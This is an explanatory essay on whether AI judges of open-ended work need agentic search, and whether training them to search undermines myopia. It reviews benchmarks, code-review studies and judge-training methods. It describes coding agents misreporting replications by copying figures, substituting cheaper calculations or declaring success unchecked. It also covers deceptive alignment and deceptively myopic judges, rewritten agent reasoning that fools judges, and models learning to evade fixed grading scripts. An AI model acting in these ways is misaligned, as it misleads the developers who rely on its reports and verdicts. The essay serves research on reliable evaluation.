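# Does judging open-ended work require agentic search, and does that search make AI judges less myopic?

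## What a myopic judge is and why agentic grading is thought to undo it

A judge is an AI model that gives a score, a preference or a pass/fail verdict on another model's work. Developers use judges to rank models, filter training data and provide the training signal for new models, largely because people are too slow and too expensive to grade at that scale. One proposal for making judges trustworthy is to keep them myopic, which means that each judge answers the question it is given and has no stake in what its answer causes. This is easy to picture when a judge reads a short answer and returns a number, but harder when it grades a research project or a large body of code and may have to plan, run programs and look through files before it can grade reliably.

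In a replication task, a developer gives a model a published machine-learning paper and asks it to reproduce the results from scratch. Some hours later, the model returns a repository of code and a report stating that the main results hold up. A second model must then judge whether the replication succeeded. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of such tasks built from 20 papers. Each submission is a repository with one script at its root that should regenerate the results, and grading one can take a human expert tens of hours.

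The report alone is weak evidence. Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, point out that a coding agent may count a replication as a success when it has copied a figure from the paper's own source files, or drawn one to match the original without using the method behind it. In *Reimagining computational quantum research with AI scientists*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave agents 59 papers in computational quantum science to reproduce. Some agents declared success without comparing their result with the paper, substituted a calculation that needed less compute, or shrank the problem without saying so. Even a number from a real run can mislead, and a reader can't tell from the text alone. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, labelled 256 numerical claims from agent-written papers by hand. About four in five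 of the unsupported numbers appeared somewhere in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run.

Rerunning the code helps, but it can miss differences between the code and the report. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) audited 96 repositories that research agents had produced. In 33 of them the code reproduced the reported numbers, but in eight of those 33 it did not match what the report described. One report in the collection credited a particular way of adding features to the data with reducing error from 0.1829 to 0.1539, but the evaluation code implemented a different technique, which someone had to read the code to notice.

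### Two pictures of judging

A direct judge receives fixed material and returns a verdict without gathering more evidence, though it may reason at length first. An agentic judge takes several actions, such as running code or searching files, and lets the results shape its next action or its verdict. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, put both into symbols. Direct judging is a single function:

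$$\hat{y} = J(x, C)$$

Here $x$ is the work, $C$ is the context supplied with it, and $\hat{y}$ is the verdict. In the replication case, $x$ might be the report and the code, and $C$ the original paper plus a rubric (a written list or tree of criteria). The judge's only information about the case is $x$, $C$ and whatever it learned in training.

Agentic judging is a loop:

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t) \;\longrightarrow\; o_t = \Omega(a_t) \;\longrightarrow\; s_{t+1} = u(s_t, a_t, o_t)$$

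and, once the loop has ended, a verdict:

$$\hat{y} = g(s_T)$$

The state $s_t$ starts as the work and its context and grows into a summary of everything the judge has done and seen. The judge uses a policy $\pi$ to choose an action $a_t$ based on that state. The action produces an observation $o_t$, the update $u$ adds the observation to the state, and after $T$ steps $g$ turns the final state into a verdict. For example, suppose the judge opens the plotting script and finds that it loads its results from a saved file. The judge adds this finding to the state, searches for the code that wrote the file, finds none, and fails the submission. In reinforcement learning, an episode is one complete run of a task, so a grading episode is everything the judge does between receiving the work and giving its verdict.

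A judge in this loop does not have to choose where it looks. It can follow a fixed script that runs the code, compares each output with the corresponding table, lists the mismatches, and stops. You and colleagues distinguish between a checking sequence set in advance, a plan that the judge draws up after seeing the work, and a procedure that it revises as findings come in. The number of steps can also be fixed, or the judge can decide when it has seen enough. In the first version of their survey, from January 2026, they called judges with predetermined workflows "procedural" and judges that pick the next tool or check in response to feedback "reactive", and they added a "self-evolving" kind that also rewrites its own criteria. Shen and colleagues built an adaptive auditing system that weighs the evidence so far after each round of execution, looks for gaps and contradictions, and changes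 its plan, until it has checked every claim it can run or has used up its budget.

You et al. count a judge as agentic only if the result of a separate check feeds into its verdict. This excludes multi-step reasoning in a single pass, however long, and a vote among several judges that each score the whole work independently. It includes a fixed test run whose outcome the judge uses. The grading in *PaperBench* is close to the border. A set procedure copies the submission to a fresh machine and runs its script, which makes it possible to tell regenerated results from ones that the candidate model wrote in by hand. The judge, which does not decide what to run, then ranks the files by relevance for each criterion, keeps the top ten, and gives a pass or a fail.

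An agentic judge can reach evidence that a direct judge cannot, but this does not necessarily make it more accurate. *AgentHorizon* (2026) tested eleven judge models on long computer tasks and found no consistent benefit from tools.

### What myopia means

*Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* (Hubinger, 2019) describes a myopic agent as one that considers only how best to answer the single question it faces, without thinking about long-term consequences. In the replication case, a myopic judge considers only whether the submission replicated the paper. A non-myopic judge might also consider that a fail would lead the developer to retrain the submitting model, or that a pass would get the result published, and adjust its verdict accordingly.

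The word "myopic" is used for two different properties, and treating them as one causes a good deal of confusion. The first is a property of training. A reward is a number the training algorithm uses as a measure of how good an action or result was. In the strictest version of myopic training, each action gets credit only for the reward that immediately follows it, which means that the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count, is zero. The second is a property of the trained model: a myopic model does not choose its actions for the sake of their later effects. Developers can set the discount factor directly, but they have to find out how the resulting model makes decisions.

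The two can come apart. Imagine a supervisor who scores each of a judge's actions on the spot, according to how much the supervisor expects it to help the eventual verdict. Training is myopic in the strict sense. Yet the judge that scores best is the one that can foresee which file will matter five steps later, so the training favours planning all the same. The point has an exact form. Let $M(s,a)$ be any function that scores an action $a$ in state $s$ immediately, and define an ordinary reward

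$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is a discount factor above zero. This is the usual definition of optimal long-run value, rearranged, with $M$ in the place of that value. A policy that picks the highest $M$ at every step is therefore also a best policy for collecting $R$ over the long run. The same behaviour is optimal under a short-sighted training scheme and under a far-sighted one, and the label on the scheme does not reveal what kind of thinking produced it. The gap runs in the other direction too, since a model whose rewards arrive late may end up acting on habits that involve no forecasting at all.

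In the discussion under the post, Hubinger raised the possibility that a capable model might be only deceptively myopic. Abram Demski objected there that a short horizon does not by itself make a system safe, because a system that looked one second ahead would consume the world's resources in half a second if that helped it in the other half. The question of how short is short enough also applies to judges, since "short" could mean the next action or the whole of the present verdict.

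Myopia is appealing because it is a weaker requirement than good values. A developer who watches a capable model behave well in tests cannot easily tell whether it has good values or behaves well because doing so benefits it during testing. Alignment researchers call the second case deceptive alignment. Hubinger argued that deceptive alignment requires the model to have something to gain from cooperating now and defecting later, and a model that gives no weight to the future has no such incentive. Hubinger also wanted a property that an overseer could verify by inspecting the model's workings, since verifying behaviour alone would mean testing every possible input, and suggested looking for a boundary in the model's reasoning past which it does not optimise. If a judge had such a boundary at its verdict, people could rely on it without first determining its goals for the world, because those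 goals could not affect the grade.

In one of Hubinger's examples, a developer trains a model to predict what a person will answer, and the person may consult the model before answering. A model optimizing for accuracy on later predictions as well could start returning blank text, since a person who gets no help is easier to predict. A myopic model would optimize only for accuracy on the current prediction. Hubinger did not present myopia as sufficient for safety, because the task must also be a good one and other training failures need their own remedies. A perfectly myopic judge can still be biased or careless, or apply a bad rubric faithfully.

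### The argument that grading undoes it

Goal-directedness is the tendency to use available abilities and resources to bring about a particular outcome. On its face, an agentic judge at work looks a good deal like this. It has tools and a budget, and it keeps using them until it has what it needs. The worry that this costs the judge its myopia can be set out as four premises:

1. Verdicts on open-ended work need evidence that is not in the supplied text.
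2. Only adaptive search can get that evidence.
3. Training a judge to search makes it goal-directed.
4. That goal-directedness extends past the verdict, to what the verdict brings about.

If all four claims hold, a judge good enough to grade open-ended work will also have a stake in the result. But each claim can fail separately, and they need different kinds of evidence. The first two are about tasks, and one can study them by looking at what graders need. The last two are about what training does to a model.

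You et al. support the first premise by pointing to the state of files, databases or running programs that a transcript does not record, and to outside facts that the judge does not know. Starace et al. add that, in practice, one cannot fully establish that code is correct without running it. The premise would fail for work that is complete on the page, such as a proof with every step written out. It might also fail if developers required the submitting model to provide the evidence. Hans and Bilionis's workflow partly does this, because it lets an agent mark a claim as replicated only after the agent has filed a record of the run, the origin of the output and a comparison with the paper, and outside checks have accepted them.

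The second premise could be false even if the first is true, because a fixed script can also fetch evidence. Defenders of the second premise can cite cases in which the useful next step depends on the last result. Shen and colleagues describe a repository whose report gave an image-quality score of 32.24, while the rerun reached only 30.66. A simple comparison would have recorded a mismatch. Their system investigated further and found that a file meant to hold the trained model's weights was actually a web page. The full experiment therefore could not run, and the system classed the claim as blocked. Researchers could measure whether a longer script could anticipate such cases and how often they decide a verdict.

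The third premise rests on how training works. If a developer rewards a judge for correct verdicts, training strengthens whatever searching led to them, and You et al. expect learned policies to take over choosing tools and deciding when to stop. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues much more broadly that systems confined to inference will lose out to agents trained by reinforcement learning, because every problem is at bottom a reinforcement-learning problem. But a judge might learn a set of checks without coming to pursue any goal. A developer could also leave the searching to ordinary, inspectable code wrapped around a model that only predicts, as *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes.

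The fourth premise extends the argument from the grading episode to what happens after it. A judge could use every tool it has to find out whether a figure was copied and still be indifferent to everything that happens once it has reported. That judge would be goal-directed during the episode but myopic about the consequences of its verdict. A direct judge with no tools might have picked up, earlier in its training, a preference about which models get deployed, so refuting the first three premises would not by itself show that a judge has no stake in its verdicts.

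## When a verdict needs evidence that the judge must go and find

Whether a verdict needs outside evidence (premise 1), and whether only adaptive search can get it (premise 2), depends a good deal on where the deciding fact is. It may be missing from what the judge receives, as when a log shows that an agent wrote a file from other files but not what those files contained. It may be in the record, but only in one of two hundred screenshots. Or the work may be a short answer that the judge can read in full. Researchers have compared judges with and without tools in all three situations, and the results differ.

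### Evidence that is missing from the record

In one computer task, an agent has to read every file in a directory, pick out all the dates in 2024, and write them in order to a new file. The agent's log shows it listing the directory, reading the files, writing the new one and declaring the task complete, but not what was in the files. A direct judge can therefore check that the list is in order, but not whether the agent missed a date. An agentic judge working in a restored copy of the directory opened the new file and compared it with three of the source files.

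*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 155 tasks and 516 recorded attempts at them, with each attempt labelled a success or a failure. The tasks cover web research, files and databases, and office software. For web research, the judge browsed the live web. For the other tasks, the researchers replayed the agent's actions to restore the machine to the state the agent had left it in, then let the judge inspect it.

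They scored judges by F1, which combines precision $P$ (how much of the work that the judge passed deserved to pass) with recall $R$ (how much of the deserving work it passed):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Tools raised the score of GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, from 59.0 to 72.4, and that of the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.2 from 64.5 to 77.3. But Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without tools, which is higher than GPT-5-mini with tools and about two points below DeepSeek with tools. On the file and database tasks, where one would expect the missing evidence to matter most, Gemini 3 Pro without tools beat both models with tools. A stronger model can apparently infer a good deal about files it has never seen from the log of an agent that worked on them.

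F1 is an awkward measure here because it rewards leniency. From the error rates that Shi and colleagues publish, one can work out that a judge which passed every attempt would average about 67, more than either of the two models managed without tools. Balanced accuracy avoids this. It is the average of the share of good work that the judge accepts and the share of bad work that it rejects:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{good work accepted}}{\text{all good work}} + \frac{\text{bad work rejected}}{\text{all bad work}}\right)$$

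Tools help both GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek even on a measure where a judge that always gives the same verdict scores 50%, whatever the mix of good and bad work. Converting the published error rates to this measure and averaging over the seven groups of tasks gives GPT-5-mini about 61% without tools and 73% with them, and DeepSeek about 65% and 75%. Those error rates don't cover Gemini 3 Pro, so it is unclear how much of its 75.1 comes from leniency.

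On the file tasks, access to the whole directory helped DeepSeek confirm successes but did almost nothing to help it catch failures. It wrongly failed 30% of successful attempts without tools and 9% with them, while the share of failed attempts it passed fell only from 50% to 49%. On spreadsheets, tools did help GPT-5-mini catch failures, reducing the share of failed attempts it passed from 37% to 9%.

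Most of the remaining mistakes were in how the judge handled evidence it had already found. When Shi and colleagues sorted DeepSeek's errors on the file tasks, a little over half were misreadings of what a tool had returned, and more than a third were bad reasoning from correct evidence. Only about one in twenty came from leaving out a necessary check, though that share reached about a fifth for spreadsheets and presentations. One task was to move all files with duplicate content into a separate folder. The judge compared the contents of every file, found that one copy of each duplicate was still in its original place, and stated the rule that made this a failure. It then passed the attempt because the agent's reading of the task was "defensible".

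Tools can also make a judge worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on the file tasks dropped from 69.8 to 62.7 when it had tools. GPT-5-mini scored 60.8 on broad web searches without tools, but 51.1 with tools in a different agent framework from the one used for the main results.

The web-research tasks are the closest the benchmark comes to grading research. Commercial "deep research" products wrote the reports, and the judge decided whether individual items were correct. One task was to find three films released on the same day in China and the United States, and the judge checked the first film by opening the box-office pages the report cited. On the tasks that needed several linked searches, tools raised DeepSeek's balanced accuracy from about 65% to 73% and GPT-5-mini's from about 62% to 68%. Several stronger judges without tools had F1 scores around 81 on the same tasks, close to DeepSeek's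 82 with tools. But about two thirds of the items were correct, so a judge that marked every item correct would have had an F1 score of about 80.

Relying too heavily on inference from logs also makes the judge depend on the agent's honesty. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that rewriting only an agent's stated reasoning raised judges' false-positive rates by up to 90% in relative terms, even though the judges also had the unaltered actions and screenshots. The agents in *AJ-Bench* were not trying to fool a judge, so a direct judge that does well there could do much worse against a model whose training had rewarded it for convincing logs.

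### Evidence buried in a long record

A recording of someone using a computer may contain everything a judge needs and still be hard to grade. One 115-step recording in *AgentHorizon* shows a person making a logo in two drawing programs. The instruction specifies a triangle, but partway through the person draws a pentagon. The person then does the recolouring and exporting as requested, and the result looks finished.

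To build the benchmark, annotators wrote pairs of closely related instructions, $A$ and $B$, that differed in an important requirement, and recorded themselves carrying out each one. A recording of $A$ is a candidate success when shown with instruction $A$ and a candidate failure when shown with instruction $B$. After reviewers checked the candidates, 523 successes and 850 failures remained. The failures are coherent and complete, so a judge has to find where the recording departs from the instruction and can't just look for crashes or unfinished work. The departure is rarely at the end of the recording. With only the instruction and the final screenshot, balanced accuracy was 49.1%, about chance.

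Direct judges received every step, each with its action and a screenshot. Agentic judges found the recording on disk and opened what they chose. Eight models did the task both ways, with these results on the harder part of the benchmark:

| Model | Direct, balanced accuracy (%) | Agentic, balanced accuracy (%) | Screenshots opened as an agent (mean, whole benchmark) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.6 | 80.9 | 11.9 |
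| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.4 | 77.7 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66.5 | 69.2 | 8.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 46.5 | 49.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 53.6 | 52.1 | 3.6 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 69.5 | 64.6 | 5.6 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 77.6 | 70.4 | 6.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60.1 | 46.8 | 1.0 |

Half of the models improved and half got worse. GPT-5.5 accepted 72% of valid recordings, up from 56%, and rejected 90% of mismatched ones, up from 81%. Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, became slightly better at rejecting mismatched recordings, but the share of valid ones it accepted fell from 94% to 75%.

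One reason may be that some agentic judges see less of the recording, as the last column suggests. The median recording has 121 steps. A direct judge sees all of them at reduced size, while an agentic judge sees only the screenshots it opens. The prompt told judges to view at least one, and Gemma 4 31B opened one on average, relying otherwise on the written log of actions. A judge that does this has less evidence than a direct judge. This can't be the whole explanation, since Gemini 3.1 Pro opened 30 and its results hardly changed.

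The comparison also changes several things at once. Each agentic judge runs inside a harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages what stays in its context. Qwen 3.6 27B scored 71.6% in one harness and 51.2% in another. GPT-5.5 scored 3.7 points lower in an open harness than in OpenAI's own, but still well above its direct score. The direct judges got screenshots shrunk to 512 by 332 pixels, so some of GPT-5.5's gain may come from sharper images. For several direct judges, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen 3.6 27B, the researchers also merged four consecutive frames into one picture.

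A third complication is that the researchers selected the harder items in a way that puts agentic judges at a disadvantage. They ran three open-weight models as agents, eight times each, and kept the items on which at most 18 of the 24 verdicts were right, so the hard items tend to be ones that open-weight agents get wrong. On the easier items, Qwen 3.6 27B still scored higher without tools (96.0%) than with them (93.6%), so the selection probably accounts for only part of its deficit with tools.

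Strictly speaking, Premise 1 is false for these recordings, because the judge already has the evidence. Searching is one way to handle their length, and it seems to help only models that search well.

### Evidence that fits on the page

For short texts, You and colleagues compared five agentic judges with three models trained to reason before judging but given no tools. They collected scores on three benchmarks in which a judge picks the better of two responses. RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning, RM-Bench contrasts subtle errors with changes of style, and JudgeBench uses harder questions with objectively correct answers.

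The best agentic system was TIR-Judge, which was trained with reinforcement learning to run code while it judges. It led on RewardBench with 89.1 and on RM-Bench with 83.7, where the best scores without tools were 86.0 and 73.9. On JudgeBench it scored 66.7, slightly behind two of the three models without tools, the better of which scored 67.7. The other four agentic judges scored below all three models without tools on both RM-Bench and JudgeBench.

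Results are mixed even on code and mathematics, where one would expect running code to help most. TIR-Judge scored 69.0 on RM-Bench's code questions, against 56.7 for the best model without tools. On JudgeBench's mathematics questions it scored 71.8, against 83.2 for the best model without tools. These systems also differ in their underlying models and training, so their scores do not isolate the effect of tools.

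You et al. conclude that agentic judges are not uniformly better, and caution that such benchmarks only partly capture evidence-seeking. That seems right. A search adds little when a judge can settle the matter by reading two paragraphs carefully. But even a short text may require outside evidence. For example, a one-line claim about a drug's dose may depend on current prescribing information that the judge never learned.

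### Code review with and without the repository

A proposed change to a program, or patch, involves all three situations. The patch itself is often short, but its effect depends on other files, which the judge may not have, and someone has to run it to get the result. *Dockerless* (2026) reports that most of the trained models that score patches still work from a fixed prompt and neither call tools nor look at the repository. It describes a judge that explores the repository before scoring.

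In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 as a code reviewer while developing the one OpenAI uses internally. People rated its comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. When GPT-5 saw only the patch, it made many useful comments but also raised many false alarms. When it could also read the repository and run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. The drop in false alarms makes sense, because a reviewer that can't see the rest of the program has to guess whether other code already handles a problem. But GPT-5 gained both abilities at once, so the comparison doesn't show which of them helped.

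A study at Meta looked at reading alone. Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, took 200 patches written by an AI agent, half of them correct, and asked a judge whether each would produce the same test results as the official fix. The judge had the official fix and could not run the repository's code. They tried four arrangements:

| Arrangement | Claude Sonnet 4.5, accuracy (%) | Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy (%) |
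|---|---|---|
| One call, with the problem and both patches | 80.0 | 86.0 |
| One call, plus the full text of every modified file | 82.0 | 87.5 |
| Free search of the repository | 84.5 | 87.0 |
| Free search with a structured template | 91.5 | 93.0 |

Opus did about as well with free search as with the modified files pasted into the prompt. The two scores, 87.5% and 87.0%, differ by one patch. Sonnet did better with search, by five patches. The large gain came with the template, which made the judge state what each patch does and trace each test through the code before reaching a verdict. The template also roughly doubled the number of steps. Ugare and Chandra used it only together with search, so their results don't show how well a judge would do with the template and pasted files.

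One of the paper's examples suggests that a script that pastes in the modified files might do well. Two patches to Django, a Python web framework, change how it prints two-digit years, and one of them calls a function named `format`. Without the template, the judge assumed this was Python's built-in function and found the patches equivalent. With the template, the judge searched for the definition and found that the file the patches modify defines its own `format`, which expects a date and crashes when it gets a number. The script would have included that definition, so the judge would only have had to check it.

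AI judges that can run code can still accept wrong answers. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, gave three Claude 5.5 models 90 Django patches that had all passed a benchmark's tests. Based on stronger tests and a later check of the labels, 55 of the patches were wrong. The reviewers had the repository and a command line, and could write and run their own tests. At the lowest of three effort settings, Opus accepted 67% of the wrong patches, Sonnet 65% and Haiku 78%. At the highest setting, Opus still accepted 45% of them, and the other two about half. The study had no reviewer without tools for comparison. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the failing test may check something that was not in the original request, so some of these acceptances may have been reasonable.

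*SWE-RM* (2025) points out that tests can't distinguish between two patches that pass the same number of tests, and that badly written tests mislead. It says a model that reads the code can give a finer score, and it cites earlier projects that got better results by combining the two methods. But *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) notes that style can sway models that only read the code. Running tests, meanwhile, can require setting up a separate environment for every patch.

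### Could a script gather the evidence instead?

A judge that needs outside evidence may not need to search for it. A fixed script could run the code, copy the relevant files and fetch each cited page, and a direct judge could then grade from the results.

For some tasks, hard-coded checks already work better than an agentic judge. *OpenComputer* (2026) compares the two against human verdicts on 120 computer tasks. The agentic judge picked out the steps most likely to hold evidence, read their screenshots and could ask for more. It agreed with the humans on 95 tasks, while checks written for the tasks agreed on 113. The checks could read the exact state of the application, while the judge had to infer it from screenshots, so the comparison mostly shows the value of better access, though here a script had that access without any agentic search. *AJ-Bench* offers similar evidence. It marks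 agentic judges right or wrong on its file and database tasks using labels that came from hand-written scripts, with people checking the results.

*BuggyMLE* (2026) goes further and gives the collected evidence to a model. It plants bugs in machine-learning code and asks agents to repair them. A single call to Claude Opus 4.8 then reviews each repaired repository, using three comparisons between the clean, buggy and repaired versions and a report on which planted changes affected the results and by how much. The judge doesn't run anything, because earlier experiments have already measured those effects. This makes it cheap enough to review thousands of repair attempts, but the method depends on having planted the bugs. Someone grading an ordinary submission doesn't know where the faults are and has no clean version to compare it with.

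A script has three weaknesses. The most obvious is that its author has to anticipate what will matter. A script written before the replication audit described earlier would probably not have checked whether a weights file was really a web page, though that check would be easy to add now. Each surprise can become a new check, and for a kind of task that recurs thousands of times, the list may eventually cover nearly everything. But the list will always lag behind new kinds of failure, and a submitting model trained against a fixed script may learn which files the script never opens.

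Tasks with many acceptable outcomes are also hard to grade with a script. *AgentHorizon* gives the examples of a spreadsheet with its rows in a different order and a logo that meets the request without matching a reference image. In these cases the verdict is mainly what is hard to script, and a script could still collect the spreadsheet or logo for a model to judge.

The third weakness is that a direct judge may treat the script's output as complete when it isn't. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested this with internet standards, which newer documents often replace. A judge saw an answer citing an outdated standard, along with the titles, dates and abstracts of that standard and its replacement, and had to notice that the citation was out of date. In some runs it also saw a line from a record of replacements. When the record was correct, judges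 caught nearly every outdated citation. Shah and colleagues then deleted the entries for 24 of the replacements, so the record listed the standards they had replaced as still in force.

Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of the 24 outdated citations from the documents alone, but only one when the incomplete record was added. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to nine, Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to nine, and the open-weight Gemma 4 26B from 13 to none. The judges still had the same documents, but they mostly passed the answers without comment. Limiting the line to the true statement that no replacement was recorded did not help. Warning the judge that the record was incomplete, or presenting it as an unverified note, restored most of the lost catches for every judge except Gemma, but false alarms also returned.

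This is a problem for simple scripted collection. If a script checks ten things and the fault is in an eleventh, the judge might do worse than it would have with no script. It makes sense for the script to list what it did not check and for the developer to test judges on packages with deliberate gaps. Adaptive search doesn't automatically solve the problem, because an agentic judge can also trust a tool that returns an incomplete answer. But an agentic judge can at least check elsewhere.

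Some designs use an agent for only part of the judging. *Agentic Rubrics* uses an agent to write the criteria for a patch before scoring it. A developer could also have a direct judge work from a scripted package and pass the case to an agentic judge, or to a person, when the package contains a contradiction. The film example from *AJ-Bench* would probably never need the second stage, because the judge only opened the pages that the report cited.

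### What survives of the two premises

Premise 1 holds for a narrower class of work than "open-ended" suggests. It is true when success depends on something nobody recorded, such as the contents of a file or the result of a run. Better models can guess some of this from a log, but their guesses are weakest when the log is misleading, which is when a developer most needs a judge. The premise does not hold for long recordings that already contain the evidence, or for most short answers. It mostly holds for replicated research and large bodies of code, the work that motivates the argument.

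Premise 2 has weaker support. None of these studies shows adaptive search beating a well-made script with the same access. In the closest comparison, the judge had the official fix and either searched the repository or was given the modified files. The stronger model did equally well both ways, and the weaker one did slightly better with search. The premise still rests on cases like the weights file, and nobody has measured how often such cases decide a verdict. A useful experiment would have one model judge the same submissions with no extra evidence, with a scripted package of evidence, and with free search, while keeping the template and computing budget fixed.

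Until someone runs it, the practical answer probably depends on how often a developer grades similar work. A developer who grades thousands of patches to the same few projects can justify writing the script and continuing to improve it. Someone who grades one replication of one paper would have to investigate the submission before knowing what the script should collect. If a model does that investigating, grading still relies on a model that searches, even though the judge itself doesn't.

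## How reinforcement learning trains judges to reason and use tools

According to premise 3, teaching a judge to search makes it goal-directed, but whether it does depends on what the training rewards. In most published methods, researchers give the judge cases whose correct verdicts they already know, let it work through each case several times, and reinforce whatever it did in the attempts that reached the correct verdict.

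### One training step

*Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple test case. A user wants a letter to a friend who has moved away, written entirely in capitals and containing the letter O at least 40 times. Answer A meets both requirements, while answer B has plenty of Os but includes some lowercase letters. The judge has to work out that A is the correct choice without seeing the label.

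The judge first writes several traces for the same pair. A trace is everything it writes up to and including the verdict. Suppose it writes four. In the first, it notices the lower-case words and picks A. In the other three, it tries to count the Os by eye, loses count and picks B. Each trace $i$ then gets a reward:

$$R_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the verdict matches the label} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

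The usual algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), turns the rewards into advantages, which measure how much better each trace did than the others in its group. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *J4R*, give the formula as

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

where $\bar{R}$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Here the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the first trace has an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58 each. Had three of the four been right, each of those would have had +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. If all four are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from the pair.

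The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights so that every token (a word or part of a word) in the first trace becomes more likely in similar situations, and every token in the other three becomes less likely. It limits the size of each update, and most recipes also penalise drift from the starting model. All the tokens in a trace share one advantage, so the sentence about lower-case words gets the same push as any pointless remark next to it. Over thousands of pairs, pointless remarks appear about equally often in right and wrong traces, so the pushes on them roughly cancel. Steps that help the judge reach right verdicts appear more often in right traces, so training makes them more likely.

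### Training judges that only reason

Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues at Meta used this method to train direct judges in *J1* (2025). They needed pairs of answers labelled better and worse, even for chat requests with no single correct answer, so they created them. For 17,000 chat prompts, a model wrote the worse answer by distorting the request and answering the distorted version. This gave a plausible answer to slightly the wrong question. For 5,000 maths problems, the worse answer was an attempt that reached the wrong result.

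Their larger judge started from Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Training raised its accuracy from 85.4% to 93.3% on RewardBench and from 48.6% to 60.0% on JudgeBench, where a pair counted as correct only if the judge chose the better answer in both orders. DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model almost ten times the size, did worse on RewardBench (90.6%) but better on JudgeBench (68.9%).

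In their reasoning traces, the trained judges set out criteria, work out a reference answer and recheck doubtful steps. Whitehouse and colleagues did not reward these habits directly, so if training strengthened them, it did so because they led to correct verdicts. That would be a mild form of instrumental behaviour, even without tools. The researchers also tried a separate reward for correctly formatted reasoning and a penalty for wrong verdicts, but neither helped overall.

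A judge can also reach the right verdict by guessing, which earns the reward half the time when there are two answers. Xu, Zhou and colleagues compared eleven judges, including some trained by reinforcement learning, and found that judges changed their choice more often on harder questions when the order of the two answers was swapped. J1's 70B judge changed its verdict on 20.6% of JudgeBench pairs.

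Ordinary GRPO can fail to correct a judge's bias toward the first answer. If a judge always picks the first answer, all its traces are right when the better answer comes first and wrong when it comes second. If the algorithm treats the two orders as separate cases, every advantage is zero. *J4R* samples 16 traces for each order and adds a second advantage computed across all 32. The wrong traces get −1 from this second term, so training discourages the judge from picking the first answer when it is worse.

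An existing 7B judge kept its choice on 69% of JudgeBench pairs and had an accuracy of 49%. Training it with ordinary GRPO, on data with equal numbers of each label, raised these figures to 73% and 52%. The researchers' method raised them to 81% and 57%, but the judge still switched on nearly one pair in five. Rewarding right verdicts evidently doesn't guarantee that the judge learns to check the answers.

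### Adding a code interpreter

TIR-Judge is the code-running judge that led two of the three benchmarks in You and colleagues' comparison. Xu, Chen and colleagues built it at Google from open-weight Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The judge writes reasoning and Python code, a sandbox runs the code, and the judge continues reasoning with the output. In the letter case, the trained 8B judge wrote a script that found 58 Os in A and 60 in B, and that only A was entirely in capitals, and it picked A. The untrained 8B model counted without running code, got 23 and 20, and picked B.

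The training set had about 26,000 preference pairs from maths, code, instruction following, chat and safety. The reward has three parts:

$$R = R_c \times \big(0.1 + 0.9 \cdot \mathbb{1}[R_t = 1 \text{ and } R_f = 1]\big)$$

$R_c$ is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. $R_t$ is 1 if the judge used the interpreter no more than three times and any code it ran produced no errors. $R_f$ is 1 if the output has the required format. On safety and general helpfulness prompts, $R_f$ also requires that the judge ran no code. $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 when it doesn't. A right verdict gets a reward of 1 if $R_t$ and $R_f$ are both 1, and 0.1 otherwise. A wrong verdict always gets 0.

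The researchers trained two versions. For TIR-Judge-Distill, they had the model imitate about 10,000 successful traces from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then applied reinforcement learning. For TIR-Judge-Zero, they used no teacher and began by applying reinforcement learning to the original model. They sampled four traces per case from the resulting model, kept only those with correct verdicts and clean code, and chose one per case, preferring traces that were short or had few tool calls. They then fine-tuned the original model on the chosen traces, applied reinforcement learning again, and repeated the cycle.

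The table gives accuracy on PPE Correctness, a set of paired answers to questions on general knowledge, maths, science, code and instruction following:

| Judge | 4B model (%) | 8B model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, text only | 60.4 | 65.5 |
| Untrained, with interpreter | 60.8 | 65.7 |
| TIR-Judge-Distill | 71.3 | 73.0 |
| TIR-Judge-Zero | 76.3 | 75.7 |

The interpreter barely helped the untrained models. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, it lowered the 8B model's score from 61.3 to 52.5, while the trained TIR-Judge-Zero scored 68.9. Some of the gain would have come from training alone, so Xu, Chen and colleagues also trained a judge on the same data with code execution switched off. That judge did worse on reasoning and instruction following, and slightly better on chat and safety.

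TIR-Judge-Zero is the best evidence here for premise 3 because it learned when to write a script and what to test without a teacher's examples. Apart from the lower reward for running code on chat and safety prompts, it had to learn this from whether its verdicts were right.

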